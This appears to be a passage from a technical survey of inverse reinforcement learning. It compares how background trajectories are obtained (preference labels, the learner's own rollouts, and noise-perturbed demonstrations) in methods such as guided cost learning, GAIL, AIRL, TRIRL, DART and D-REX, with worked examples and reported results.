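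A program with access to the true dynamics supplied all these labels, so the results do not show how well people would do. The maze test measured prediction accuracy and uncertainty, but did not include training a policy in the repaired model to see whether it still found shortcuts. RENEW also does not learn a reward. It could supply a better model to a method such as Offline ML-IRL, but this would mean adding human judgements to the recorded data.

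## The case for sampling from the learner's current policy

RENEW relies on preference labels to find the errors in a learned model. Running the learner in the real environment, or in an accurate simulator, exposes these errors directly. The second group of researchers therefore wants to use fresh rollouts of the learner's current policy as the background trajectories.

The main argument for sampling from the learner's current policy is that the reward should be tested on the states the learner will visit when deployed, and its own policy determines which states those are. Suppose a careful driver provides the demonstrations, and a partly fitted reward rates the ditch above the road. The demonstrations contain no ditch states, so an update that uses only them may leave the error in place. A learner trained on this reward drives into the ditch, so its rollouts contain many ditch states, and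 the next update lowers the reward there. The more strongly an error draws the learner to certain states, the more often those states appear in the rollouts. Rollouts also make it possible to use the reward form of the performance gap, whose worst case grows linearly rather than quadratically with the horizon.

The drawback of sampling from the learner's current policy is that the learner has to make a mistake, at least in simulation, before the update can correct it. In a large environment, the learner may also search for a very long time before it reaches the states that matter.

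### The maximum entropy model

The maximum entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, shows exactly where the rollouts enter. It treats the expert as choosing among whole trajectories at random, with better ones more likely. If R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory τ, its probability is

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

The partition function Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every trajectory the environment allows. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expert can make mistakes under this model, but a trajectory becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls.

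The exponential comes from a principle about missing information. Many probability distributions over trajectories would accumulate each feature φₖ in the same average amount as the expert. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them, which assumes nothing beyond those averages. Maximising the entropy, −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), under these constraints gives

log p(τ) = α₁φ₁(τ) + … + α_dφ_d(τ) + constant,

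where each α is the multiplier attached to one constraint. The weighted sum is the reward, in the same form that Ng and Russell used, and the constant is −log Z.

To fit the weights, we make the demonstrations as likely as possible. The log-probability of a demonstration is R(τ) − log Z, so the quantity to maximise is

L = (average of R over the demonstrations) − log Z.

The derivative of Z with respect to αₖ is the sum of exp(R(τ))φₖ(τ) over all trajectories. Dividing by Z turns exp(R(τ)) into the probability p(τ), and therefore

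∂L/∂αₖ = (average of φₖ over the demonstrations) − (average of φₖ over trajectories drawn from p).

This is the expert's feature average minus the model's. Updates raise the weight of any feature whose average is higher for the expert than for the model, and they stop when the two averages match. If the reward is a neural network, the derivative of R with respect to each network parameter replaces φₖ and the rest stays the same.

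The demonstrations supply the first average. The second average, like Z, covers trajectories that the expert may never have taken, so background trajectories are used to estimate it.

A commuter has three routes to work, with total rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to a Z of about 11.1, so the model predicts that the commuter takes the routes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This sum has only three terms, but a task with two actions and 50 steps has more than a quadrillion action sequences. Early applications computed Z exactly with dynamic programming. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) point out in *Guided Cost Learning* that this is practical only in small, discrete environments.

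### Estimating Z from a sample

Importance sampling estimates such a sum from random draws. A sampler draws each trajectory τ with a known probability q(τ), and we average the weights exp(R(τ))/q(τ) over the draws. Dividing by q corrects for the sampler drawing some trajectories more often than others. For the same reward, a trajectory drawn half as often gets twice the weight. The estimate is right on average for any sampler that gives every trajectory some chance.

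The estimate from a single batch can still be badly wrong. If the sampler picks the commuter's best route 1% of the time and each of the others 49.5% of the time, then 50 draws miss the best route with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and the estimate of Z is about 3.8. If the best route appears once, its weight of 739 raises the estimate to about 18. The estimates average 11.1 over all possible batches, but a single batch of 50 is unlikely to give a value close to that.

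This error distorts the learned reward. Suppose the reward is already correct and the commuter's recorded choices match the model's 67%, 24% and 9%, so the true gradient is zero. If a batch misses the best route, the estimated probability of that route is zero. The update therefore raises the route's reward, with a gradient of 0.67, and lowers the rewards of the other two. If later batches also miss the route, its reward keeps rising. Finn and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they fitted neural networks with small batches. The objective frequently became unbounded unless they added demonstrations to the background set.

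*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) uses importance weights with a fixed sampler. It avoids computing an optimal policy for each candidate reward, which is nearly impossible when the state space is large or continuous. The method can reuse the same background trajectories for every candidate, changing only the weights. In tests on simulated car racing, a gridworld and a ball-in-a-cup game, it learned good policies from a few demonstrations. According to Finn and colleagues, its sampler was uniform, while a related 2013 method sampled near the demonstrations.

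With either choice, the designer decides where to sample before knowing the reward. If the sampler seldom produces the trajectories with high reward, drawing more samples helps only slowly. The commuter's sampler, which draws the best route 1% of the time, needs about 300 draws to cut the chance of missing that route to 5%, and in a robot task the good trajectories may be far rarer than 1%.

The ideal sampler picks each trajectory with probability exp(R(τ))/Z. Every importance weight then equals Z, so a single draw gives Z exactly. A learner that maximises the current reward plus a bonus for randomness reaches these same probabilities. In theory, the learner is therefore the best source of background trajectories, provided it has finished adapting to the current reward. Each change to the reward changes the ideal probabilities, so the sampler has to be updated too.

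Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, describe a safeguard for a learner that lags behind. Half the draws come from the demonstrations and half from the learner, so the weight becomes

exp(R(τ)) / (½p(τ) + ½q(τ)).

The denominator is at least ½exp(R(τ))/Z, so no weight exceeds 2Z, which is about 22 for the commuter. Even with the poor sampler, the best route now makes up 34% of the draws, and the chance of missing it in 50 draws is about one in a billion. The typical error in the estimate of Z falls from about 10 to about 1.

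These figures assume that the demonstrations follow p, which is true only once the reward fits them. Nobody knows the demonstrations' real density, so one has to substitute the current model or a simpler estimate. With the current model, the cap of 2Z still holds, but the estimate of Z remains biased until the reward improves.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel's guided cost learning uses the learner as an adaptive sampler. (A cost is a reward with its sign reversed.)

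1. Start with a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller and add the new trajectories to a stored set.
3. Update the reward with the gradient above, using importance weights and the whole stored set.
4. Improve the controller on the new reward, but limit how far it can move in one round. Then return to step 2.

Ng and Russell's algorithm solved the task completely for each candidate reward, while guided cost learning takes only one partial step toward a solution. The limit on that step also keeps the controller from overfitting to an early, poor reward.

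Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with the two fixed-sampler methods on three simulated tasks: steering around obstacles, reaching with a jointed arm, and pushing a peg into a hole. It could generally handle harder tasks than the other two. Giving the fixed-sampler methods more background trajectories generally did not improve them, because the extra ones came from the same distribution.

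They then trained a PR2, a research robot with arms, to place a plate gently into a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. People guided the robot's arm through each task 25 to 30 times. The success rates were as follows:

| Task | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
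|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network reward | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network reward | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler affine reward | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The difference in results probably comes from the adaptive sampling, because both methods used the same kind of reward network and the same penalties against overfitting, and both started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations. On the dish task, the relative entropy method even had slightly more background trajectories, 100 against 90. The last row shows that good sampling does not help if the reward function is too simple for the task. These results are ten years old and cover only one robot and two tasks, so their main value now is historical.

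The last column shows that the learned pouring reward transferred poorly. When the researchers moved the target cup and trained a new policy on the fixed reward, the policy succeeded only 34% of the time. When they refitted the reward while training at the new position, the policy succeeded 84.7% of the time. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned reward is local, meaning that it accounts for the demonstrations only near the sampled trajectories. For such tasks they keep the policy and discard the reward. They suspect that rollouts in the new situation help because a few demonstrations cover little of the task's variation. These results support sampling wherever the learner will work, but they are disappointing for anyone who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere.

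Sampling is much easier when the transition rule is known. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, extended guided cost learning to social media. Their state is the share of people posting on each topic, and an action is a table of probabilities for moving between topics. Multiplying the two gives the next state, so a rollout requires only arithmetic. They report that their method predicted the population's activity significantly better than the baselines did.

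### What old rollouts cost

Rollouts on a physical robot are slow, so guided cost learning keeps the old ones. The importance weights must therefore account for the earlier policies that produced them. If the stored set comes in equal parts from policies q₁ to qₖ, the denominator of each trajectory's weight is its average probability under all of them, (q₁(τ) + … + qₖ(τ))/k.

Leaving out the importance weights biases the reward. Suppose half the commuter's stored trips come from the old sampler, which took the best route 1% of the time, and half come from the current learner, which now matches the model and takes it 67% of the time. The best route then makes up 34% of the stored trips. An unweighted update would use this 34% as the learner's current rate and raise the best route's reward, which was already correct. Finn and colleagues tested this on a small point-mass task with a known true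 distribution, and recovered that distribution only when they used both the importance weights and the bonus for randomness.

Importance weights remove the bias but add noise, especially in long tasks. The ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under two policies is the product of the action-probability ratios at each step. If the current policy is 10% more likely than an old one to take each action in a 100-step trajectory, the ratio for the whole trajectory is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A few trajectories with such weights would dominate the estimate. Dividing instead by the trajectory's average probability under all k policies that generated the data limits the weight to k, but only when the data include fresh rollouts from the current policy. Old rollouts can therefore supplement new ones but can't replace them for long.

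### The link to generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of models trained against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. Finn, Christiano and colleagues prove that guided cost learning is a GAN whose discriminator has a special form.

If real samples have density p and generated ones density q, the best possible discriminator outputs

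D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)).

An ordinary GAN has to learn this whole ratio because it cannot evaluate q. In inverse reinforcement learning the generator is the learner's policy, which assigns a known probability to every action. The discriminator therefore only has to learn p, which we can write as exp(R(τ))/Z:

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

We train this discriminator to tell demonstrations from rollouts. The value of Z that minimises its classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate from the half-and-half mixture. The gradient for R is the maximum entropy gradient, and the generator's loss equals the learner's objective of reward plus entropy, up to a constant. Classifying trajectories is therefore the same computation as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations.

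In the commuter example, when the reward is correct and the learner takes the best route only 1% of the time, the discriminator gives that route a probability of 0.985 of being the expert's. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every route. The fitted rewards are 2, 1 and 0 in both cases, because q accounts for the change in the learner. Finn and colleagues suggest that making the rewards independent of the learner's policy in this way may make training significantly more stable.

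The paper also gives a reason to train this way instead of fitting the expert's actions directly. A driver may pass a parked lorry on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If a policy can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles, fitting it by likelihood centres the curve on the lorry. An adversarially trained policy tends to pick one side, because a discriminator can easily distinguish collisions from the expert's driving. The learner loses some of the expert's variety but produces a realistic trajectory. This advantage applies when the policy is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the expert's full distribution of actions.

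### GAIL and AIRL

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses an ordinary discriminator without the learner's density. It compares individual state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. Writing ρ(s,a) for the visitation distribution, the best discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_expert(s,a) / (ρ_expert(s,a) + ρ_learner(s,a)).

*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo et al., 2026) calls GAIL and its variants the standard approach to learning a policy from demonstrations. GAIL gives the learner a higher reward for state-action pairs that resemble the expert's.

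In the road and ditch example, the expert goes straight on the road at every step. The learner that swerves with probability 0.1 goes straight on the road in about 59% of its steps, so the discriminator's output for going straight is 1/1.59, or 0.63, and its output for the ditch is 0. When the learner swerves only 1% of the time, the output for going straight falls to 0.51. Once the learner matches the expert, the output on the road is 0.5, and fresh rollouts never reach the ditch, so the latest data don't constrain the output there. The final discriminator is useless as a reward, and GAIL discards it and keeps the policy.

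GAIL's reward measures how the learner currently differs from the expert, so it goes out of date as the learner changes. In the commuter example, the learner takes the best route 1% of the time and the expert takes it 67% of the time, which is 67 times as often. If the learner trained fully on the logarithm of that ratio, even with the bonus for randomness, it would end up taking the best route 99% of the time. That is more often than the expert does, so the reward from the next discriminator would have to push the learner back towards the other routes.

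In practice GAIL refits the discriminator after a few policy steps, which limits the swings. Diwan and colleagues still attribute GAIL's instability to this combination of local rewards and partly trained policies. A discriminator that recognises all the learner's behaviour with near certainty is also a problem, because it gives the learner little indication of which actions were closer to the expert's.

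Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, puts the learner's action probabilities back into the discriminator, one step at a time:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s)).

It makes the same comparison between expert and learner steps, but f can stay fixed while π changes. When the learner matches the expert and D is 0.5, exp f equals π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the policy. As in IQ-Learn, that logarithm is Q(s,a) − V(s), known as the advantage, which depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. AIRL tries to separate the two by writing

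f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h are meant to absorb the change in value from one state to the next, leaving g as the reward. Diwan and colleagues consider AIRL's reward still entangled with the policy. Whether it transfers to a changed environment is a question about how rewards behave outside the data they were learned from.

### Cutting the number of samples

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn from each observation as it arrives. It is meant for cases such as a target that must work out a radar's goals while the radar is chasing it. The difficulty is log Z, because the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into one term per sample.

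They replace log Z with an upper bound. The logarithm of an average is at most the average of the logarithms plus a constant, as long as the importance weights stay between two fixed positive limits. With the bound in place, the quantity to maximise becomes

(average reward of the demonstrations) − (average reward of the rollouts).

This is the reward form of the performance gap, which the adversary maximises in the game of Swamy and colleagues. The method now needs only one sampled trajectory for each expert sample. It changes the reward's parameters by the difference between the two gradients, multiplied by a matrix that accumulates information about curvature and acts as an adaptive step size. It then updates the policy and discards the data.

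The gradient no longer contains importance weights, although guided cost learning needed them to recover the true distribution. The two results are compatible because minimising an upper bound does not necessarily minimise the quantity it bounds. For the commuter and the 1% sampler, even the tightest version of the bound on log Z is 5.8, while the true value is 2.4. The bound can be exact if the sampler matches the current reward. Dropping the weights is therefore safest when the policy continues to match the reward as it changes, which Ghanem and colleagues try to ensure by updating the policy after every sample.

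They tested it with one expert trajectory per task. The scores below are averages over all training episodes, with 1 equal to the expert's score, so both faster learning and better final performance raise them.

| Task | Recursive method | Guided cost learning | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 (AIRL) |
| MountainCar | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.25 (ML-IRL) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.50 | −0.23 | −0.32 (ML-IRL) |
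| Hopper | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 (SQIL) |

In the radar task, the learned reward led to an average total of 925 on the radar's true objective, compared with 423 for guided cost learning, 197 for AIRL and 153 for GAIL.

The saving in samples is smaller than it looks, because the policy is a planner that chooses its actions by simulating many candidate trajectories, between 500 and 3,500 in the four tasks above. The method reduces the number of trajectories executed but assumes a simulator that can generate these candidates. Ghanem and colleagues also used this planner in all the rival methods, so the low scores for GAIL and AIRL do not describe those methods in their usual form. The curvature matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters, which was manageable because the networks for the control tasks had only two layers of 16 units. Ghanem and colleagues propose approximations for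 larger networks but have not yet tried them.

### Restoring stability

Trust region inverse reinforcement learning (TRIRL) addresses the instability of adversarial training. Older maximum entropy methods improved steadily because they found the optimal policy for each reward before changing the reward, but this is too slow for complex robots. Diwan and colleagues found a way to keep the policy optimal for the current reward using only a local search.

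Each round begins with a discriminator, which estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's visitation distribution and the learner's. GAIL would use the latest discriminator as the reward. TRIRL instead blends a fraction ε of its estimate into the running reward:

proposed reward = (1 − ε) × old reward + εβ × log(ρ_expert/ρ_learner),

where β sets the importance of matching the expert. The learner then looks for the best policy on the proposed reward within a trust region, a limit on how far the new policy may differ from the old. Let η be the strength of the penalty that enforces this limit. TRIRL then goes back and shrinks the reward step from ε to ε/(1 + η).

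The correction works because the old policy was optimal for the old reward. Penalising departures from a policy has the same effect as adding η times the logarithm of that policy to the reward and dividing the total by 1 + η. For an optimal policy, that logarithm equals the old reward plus terms that measure the change in value between successive states, and those terms do not affect which policy is best. Without them, the result is an average of the proposed reward and the old one, with weights 1 and η, which is the same reward that the smaller step produces.

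If the commuter's old rewards are all 0, the old policy picks the three routes with equal probability. With proposed rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and η = 1, the restricted search ends with probabilities of about 51%, 31% and 19%. This is the maximum entropy policy for rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, which are halfway between the old rewards and the proposed ones, so TRIRL records those as the new rewards. The next round therefore starts with a policy and a reward that match.

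With exact calculations, each round of TRIRL is guaranteed to bring the learner's visitation distribution closer to the expert's. In a small gridworld, where exact calculation is possible, TRIRL recovered the expert's policy. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only approximate with neural networks.

On eight simulated locomotion tasks with 20 random seeds each, TRIRL had an aggregate score of 0.79, where 1 is the expert's level. GAIL scored 0.33, LSIQ (an extension of IQ-Learn) scored 0.18, and AIRL scored 0.17. GAIL still performed poorly with the same trust-region component, so that component alone does not explain the gain. TRIRL also kept working with a nearly perfect discriminator, which typically made GAIL fail.

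This is the best evidence so far that learner rollouts don't have to make training unstable, but it has limits. The strongest version of TRIRL enforces the limit separately in every state, which departs slightly from the theorem, and the version closer to the theory scored 0.63. In a separate experiment on learning reusable rewards, a variant of TRIRL did worse than AIRL on Hopper, scoring 0.49 against 0.68. The researchers also ran and tuned all the rival methods themselves.

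Sampling still takes a lot of time with TRIRL. It took 71 to 82 seconds per million steps on a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 51 for GAIL, and training runs on the standard tasks lasted tens of millions of steps. A physical robot making 20 decisions a second would need more than two weeks of continuous operation to collect 30 million steps.

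## The case for perturbed trajectories

The third group of researchers deliberately creates informative mistakes by adding noise to behaviour that is already good, rather than waiting two weeks for a robot to make them.

Suppose an instructor occasionally nudges the steering while the careful driver is at the wheel. The recording then includes moments near the edge of the road, which undisturbed driving would rarely produce, and the driver's corrections. We can use those moments to learn what the reward has to penalise and the corrections to learn how to recover. The nudged trajectories also stay close to good driving, while an untrained learner's first rollouts may look nothing like it. And because the instructor knows how hard each nudge was, we can roughly estimate how bad each trajectory is without anyone having to judge it.

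Researchers have added noise to a recorded or planned trajectory, which usually requires a simulator. They have also added it to the expert's controls during a demonstration, which usually requires an expert who will put up with the disturbance, and to a policy cloned from the expert, which usually requires somewhere to run a policy that performs badly.

### Noise around a demonstration or a plan

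Maximum entropy methods need background trajectories to estimate the partition function, and the cheapest source is the demonstration itself, copied with noise in the controls. Path integral inverse reinforcement learning, which Kalakrishnan and colleagues developed between 2010 and 2013, samples in this way. For one demonstration τ* and other trajectories τ₁ to τₙ, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, write the model as

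P(τ*) = exp(−C(τ*)) / [exp(−C(τ*)) + exp(−C(τ₁)) + … + exp(−C(τₙ))],

where C is the total cost of a trajectory. Fitting looks for the cost that makes the demonstration stand out most. If each of 20 noisy copies costs 3 more than the demonstration, P(τ*) is 0.50, and if each costs 5 more, it is 0.88.

The copies can only provide information about features on which they differ from the demonstration. Suppose a robot arm reaches around a box, keeping 30 cm away from it, and the noise shifts its path by at most 10 cm. No copy touches the box, so the cost term for collisions is zero in all 21 trajectories, and P(τ*) is the same whatever weight that term has. The fitted cost is therefore local, like the pouring reward that guided cost learning produced. An arm that starts from a different position and plans with this cost may go straight through the box.

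Mehrdad and colleagues therefore replace the noisy copies with trajectories that are optimal for the current cost estimate. Their method starts with cost weights near zero, so the first trajectories head straight for the goal and hit the obstacles, and the next update can raise the cost of collisions. Each trajectory τᵢ enters the partition function with a weight of exp(C(τ*) − C(τᵢ)), calculated with the latest cost estimate, so trajectories whose estimated cost is still low count most. The method accepts an update only if the new optimal trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or cost. Old trajectories soon have negligible weight, and in the experiments the method kept only the most recent one.

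They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a target among four boxes. Their method learned a working cost function from 14 trajectories. With a path integral method that used 20 noisy copies, the arm mostly stood still. A related method that started with noisy copies and then added optimal trajectories needed 55 trajectories. The noisy copies never passed through the boxes, as the argument above predicts, but Mehrdad and colleagues attribute the motionless arm to a different problem, the path integral method's poor balancing of two opposing cost terms. The test used a single demonstration, which the same solver had generated from a cost function built from the same features.

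*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) keeps the samples local but moves them along as the task proceeds. It perturbs the learner's plan instead of the expert's trajectory.

1. In the current state, take the planned sequence of the next K controls and make many copies with Gaussian noise.
2. Run each copy in a simulator and give it more weight the lower its cost is under the current estimate.
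3. Raise the cost of the states that the heavily weighted copies visit, and lower the cost of the states in the matching stretch of the expert's demonstrations.
4. Average the copies with the same weights to obtain a better plan. Execute its first control and repeat from the next state.

The method does not need the expert's actions, because it fits the cost to states alone. But step 2 resets the simulator to the current state for every copy, at every step of the task.

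Here the samples are local in time as well, and K determines how far ahead they reach. On Hopper, a 1,000-step task, the score rose quickly with K = 5 but stopped at about 1,100. With K = 20, it stabilised above 3,000 within a million steps. With K = 100, it ended only slightly higher and took more than ten million steps. If the samples end before the consequences of an action appear, the learned cost can't account for those consequences.

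The method did best when the experimenters added noise to the expert's controls. At the highest noise level on Hopper, it reached 96% of the expert's score, while f-IRL, a method that matches the states the expert visits, reached 43% and GAIL 24%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which assumes Gaussian noise, the same kind the experimenters added. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human errors have more structure. They also warn that optimising locally may tie the learned cost to the planner used to learn it.

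### Disturbing the expert

A noisy copy of a demonstration shows what happens after a mistake, but not what the expert would do next. Disturbing the expert during the demonstration can show how they respond. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) present this in *DART* as an alternative to DAgger, which runs the learner and asks the expert to label the states it reaches. They argue that DAgger is tedious for people, needs repeated retraining and can take a physical robot into dangerous states.

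DART adds random noise to the expert's controls and trains the learner on the action the expert intended, while the robot executes the disturbed one. The noise level matters a great deal, as the road and ditch example shows. Suppose the learner swerves at one step in ten, and the last of the ten stretches of road contains a junction found nowhere else. Experimenters record 20 runs in which noise makes the careful driver swerve with a fixed probability at each step. On average, they get the following:

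| Chance of swerving at each step | Runs that enter the ditch | Runs that reach the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 0.04 |

At 1%, the recordings barely cover the ditch, where the learner spends a third of its time. At 50%, they cover the ditch thoroughly but are mostly irrelevant to good driving, because almost none of them reach the junction. At 10%, states appear in the recordings as often as they will when the learner drives.

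DART aims for this match. Since nobody knows the trained learner's errors in advance, it estimates them in rounds:

1. Record some demonstrations, with an initial guess at the noise or with none.
2. Train a learner on all the demonstrations so far.
3. Measure how the learner's actions differ from the expert's in the recorded states. If the actions are discrete, the noise level is the share of steps on which the two disagree. If they are continuous, the noise is Gaussian, and its covariance is the average of (learner's action − expert's action)(learner's action − expert's action)ᵀ.
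4. Scale the noise to a guess of the final learner's total error, record more demonstrations with it, and return to step 2.

*Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), a later method that builds on DART, describes step 3 as a maximum likelihood problem. This step chooses the noise level that makes the disturbed expert most likely to take the learner's actions.

Laskey and colleagues prove that the learner's loss on its own trajectories differs from its loss on the noisy demonstrations by at most T√(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two distributions of trajectories are. Without noise, a deterministic expert has zero probability of producing any trajectory that contains one of the learner's mistakes, so D is infinite. Any Gaussian noise makes D finite, but because the loss can never exceed T, the bound is informative only when D is below 2.

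The experiments are more persuasive. On four simulated robots, with a program as the expert, DART performed as well as DAgger. On Humanoid, the hardest of the four, it took a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. Noise of a fixed size, chosen without regard to the learner, did not perform well. In another test, noise in random directions worked about as well as DART's when its total size was right, but noise that was much too large or too small could raise the loss drastically.

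Four people then taught a Toyota robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard, giving 40 demonstrations for each policy. Policies trained with ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained with noise at three times the measured error. At six times the measured error, the success rate was 72%, and Laskey and colleagues suggest that this much noise may have been too high for the demonstrators. Their theory assumes that the disturbance doesn't change how the expert acts. This is true of a program, but a person who feels the controls jerk may tense up or overcorrect, and the learner will copy that too. The study had only four demonstrators, all with robotics experience, so it is unclear how others would cope.

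DART trains a policy and does not infer a reward, but an inverse method could use the same recordings if they stored both the expert's intended action and the disturbed action that led to the next state. In either case, the expert can only demonstrate recovery from mistakes that can be corrected, and disturbing the expert's actions is unsafe where they can't be, such as when driving beside a cliff.

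In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang and colleagues study continuous control, where cloning errors can grow exponentially. They prove that in benign environments, a learner can limit this growth with ordinary demonstrations if it commits to short sequences of actions instead of reacting at every step. In less benign environments, they find that the expert's data must change, and that adding noise while the expert acts is a simple and practical way to change them. This strengthens the case for DART's basic idea, although the result is about imitating actions and does not directly address rewards.

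### Ranking rollouts by their noise

Noise can be added without the expert present. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) add noise to a cloned policy and label each resulting trajectory with the amount of noise used. Their method, D-REX, is meant for demonstrators who try to do the task well but don't fully succeed.

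1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations.
2. Choose a series of noise levels between 0 and 1. At level η, the policy takes a random action with probability η and the clone's action otherwise. Run it several times at each level.
3. Label every rollout from a lower noise level as better than every rollout from a higher one.
4. Fit a reward under which the better rollouts have higher totals. The preference formula is the one RENEW uses, with a rollout's total reward in place of its log-probability.
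5. Train a new policy on the finished reward.

The method rewards features that become rarer in the rollouts as the noise increases, and it can ignore features that are equally common at every noise level. If the learned reward continues this trend past the demonstrations, the new policy may do better than the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues describe the earlier path integral method as a special case with a single noise level and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

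There is also a theoretical reason to use rankings. Each comparison rules out the candidate rewards that would rank the two trajectories the other way. Under simplifying assumptions, a random comparison eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so seven comparisons would remove about 99% of them. However, comparisons between noise levels are not random, and many repeat the same information.

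D-REX learned from one mediocre demonstration for each of two simulated robots and ten for each of seven Atari games. It beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. It scored 973 on HalfCheetah, compared with 188 for the demonstration, and 2,072 on Hopper, compared with 1,168. GAIL did better on Hopper, scoring 2,700. The table gives the results for the games. Its last column shows the scores of a policy trained in the same way on a reward of +1 for every step the game continues.

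| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Behaviour cloning | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 624 |

On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, trying to stay alive was enough to beat the best demonstration, so part of D-REX's advantage may come from a reward for survival. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX, because a player can survive in them indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX's Q*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Brown and colleagues also report the best of three training runs for each task, so the scores are higher than a typical run would give.

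### When more noise is not worse

D-REX depends on the assumption that performance falls as noise rises, which Brown and colleagues support with a calculation. If the clone picks the best action with probability β, and there are many possible actions, a rollout of T steps at noise level η contains on average T(1 − β(1 − η)) mistakes. With β at 0.8 and 100 steps, that is 20 mistakes without noise, 60 at η = 0.5 and 100 at η = 1. The calculation treats states as independent and counts mistakes without measuring how much each one lowers performance. In their experiments, average performance did fall almost steadily as noise rose.

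But the method needed two adjustments for the Atari games. A clone without any noise often got stuck, for instance by never releasing a new ball in Breakout, so the lowest noise level had to be slightly above zero. In these cases, a little noise improved the clone, contrary to the assumption. Some learned reward functions also gave a small positive reward just for staying alive, which led the new policy to wait at the start screen. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward.

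Even where the assumption holds on average, the ranking can be wrong about particular states. In the InitShift tree, the expert goes right twice to a leaf worth +2, and we assume that the clone goes right everywhere. Going left twice takes two random departures from the clone's policy and leads to a leaf worth +1, while going left and then right takes only one and leads to a leaf worth −1. Average reward falls steadily with noise, from 2 at η = 0 to 0.81 at η = 0.5 and 0.25 at η = 1. But the +1 leaf is especially rare at low noise because reaching it takes two departures, so D-REX would give it a lower reward than the −1 leaf. A learner that could reach only those two leaves would then choose the wrong one. The noise level measures distance from the clone's policy, which is only loosely related to how bad the outcome is.

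### Fitting a curve instead of a ranking

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that a ranking discards the size of the noise. They prove that, with one trajectory at each of three noise levels, D-REX's loss places the middle trajectory's total reward halfway between the other two, whatever the middle noise level is.

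In the road-and-ditch example, suppose the clone is perfect and random actions swerve half the time. The true expected total is 0 without noise and −8.0 when every action is random, so the halfway point is −4.0. The correct value for the middle trajectory is −6.2 if the middle noise level is 50%, but −0.2 if it is 1%. D-REX's loss has the same optimum in both cases.

This objection applies fully only if the reward function is flexible enough to give each trajectory any total. If it had two values, one for the road and one for the ditch, the number of steps in the ditch would determine each trajectory's total, and the middle total could not move to the halfway point. The neural networks that D-REX uses are much more flexible.

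The remedy, self-supervised reward regression or SSRR, estimates how performance depends on noise. Chen and colleagues added noise to trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated control tasks and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve,

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

The four constants c, k, x₀ and y₀ differ between tasks. SSRR first runs AIRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It then adds noise to that policy, scores the rollouts with the rough reward and fits the curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward to bring each rollout's total as close as possible to the curve's value at that rollout's noise level. The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward's scores, but it can't correct the scores if their overall trend is wrong.

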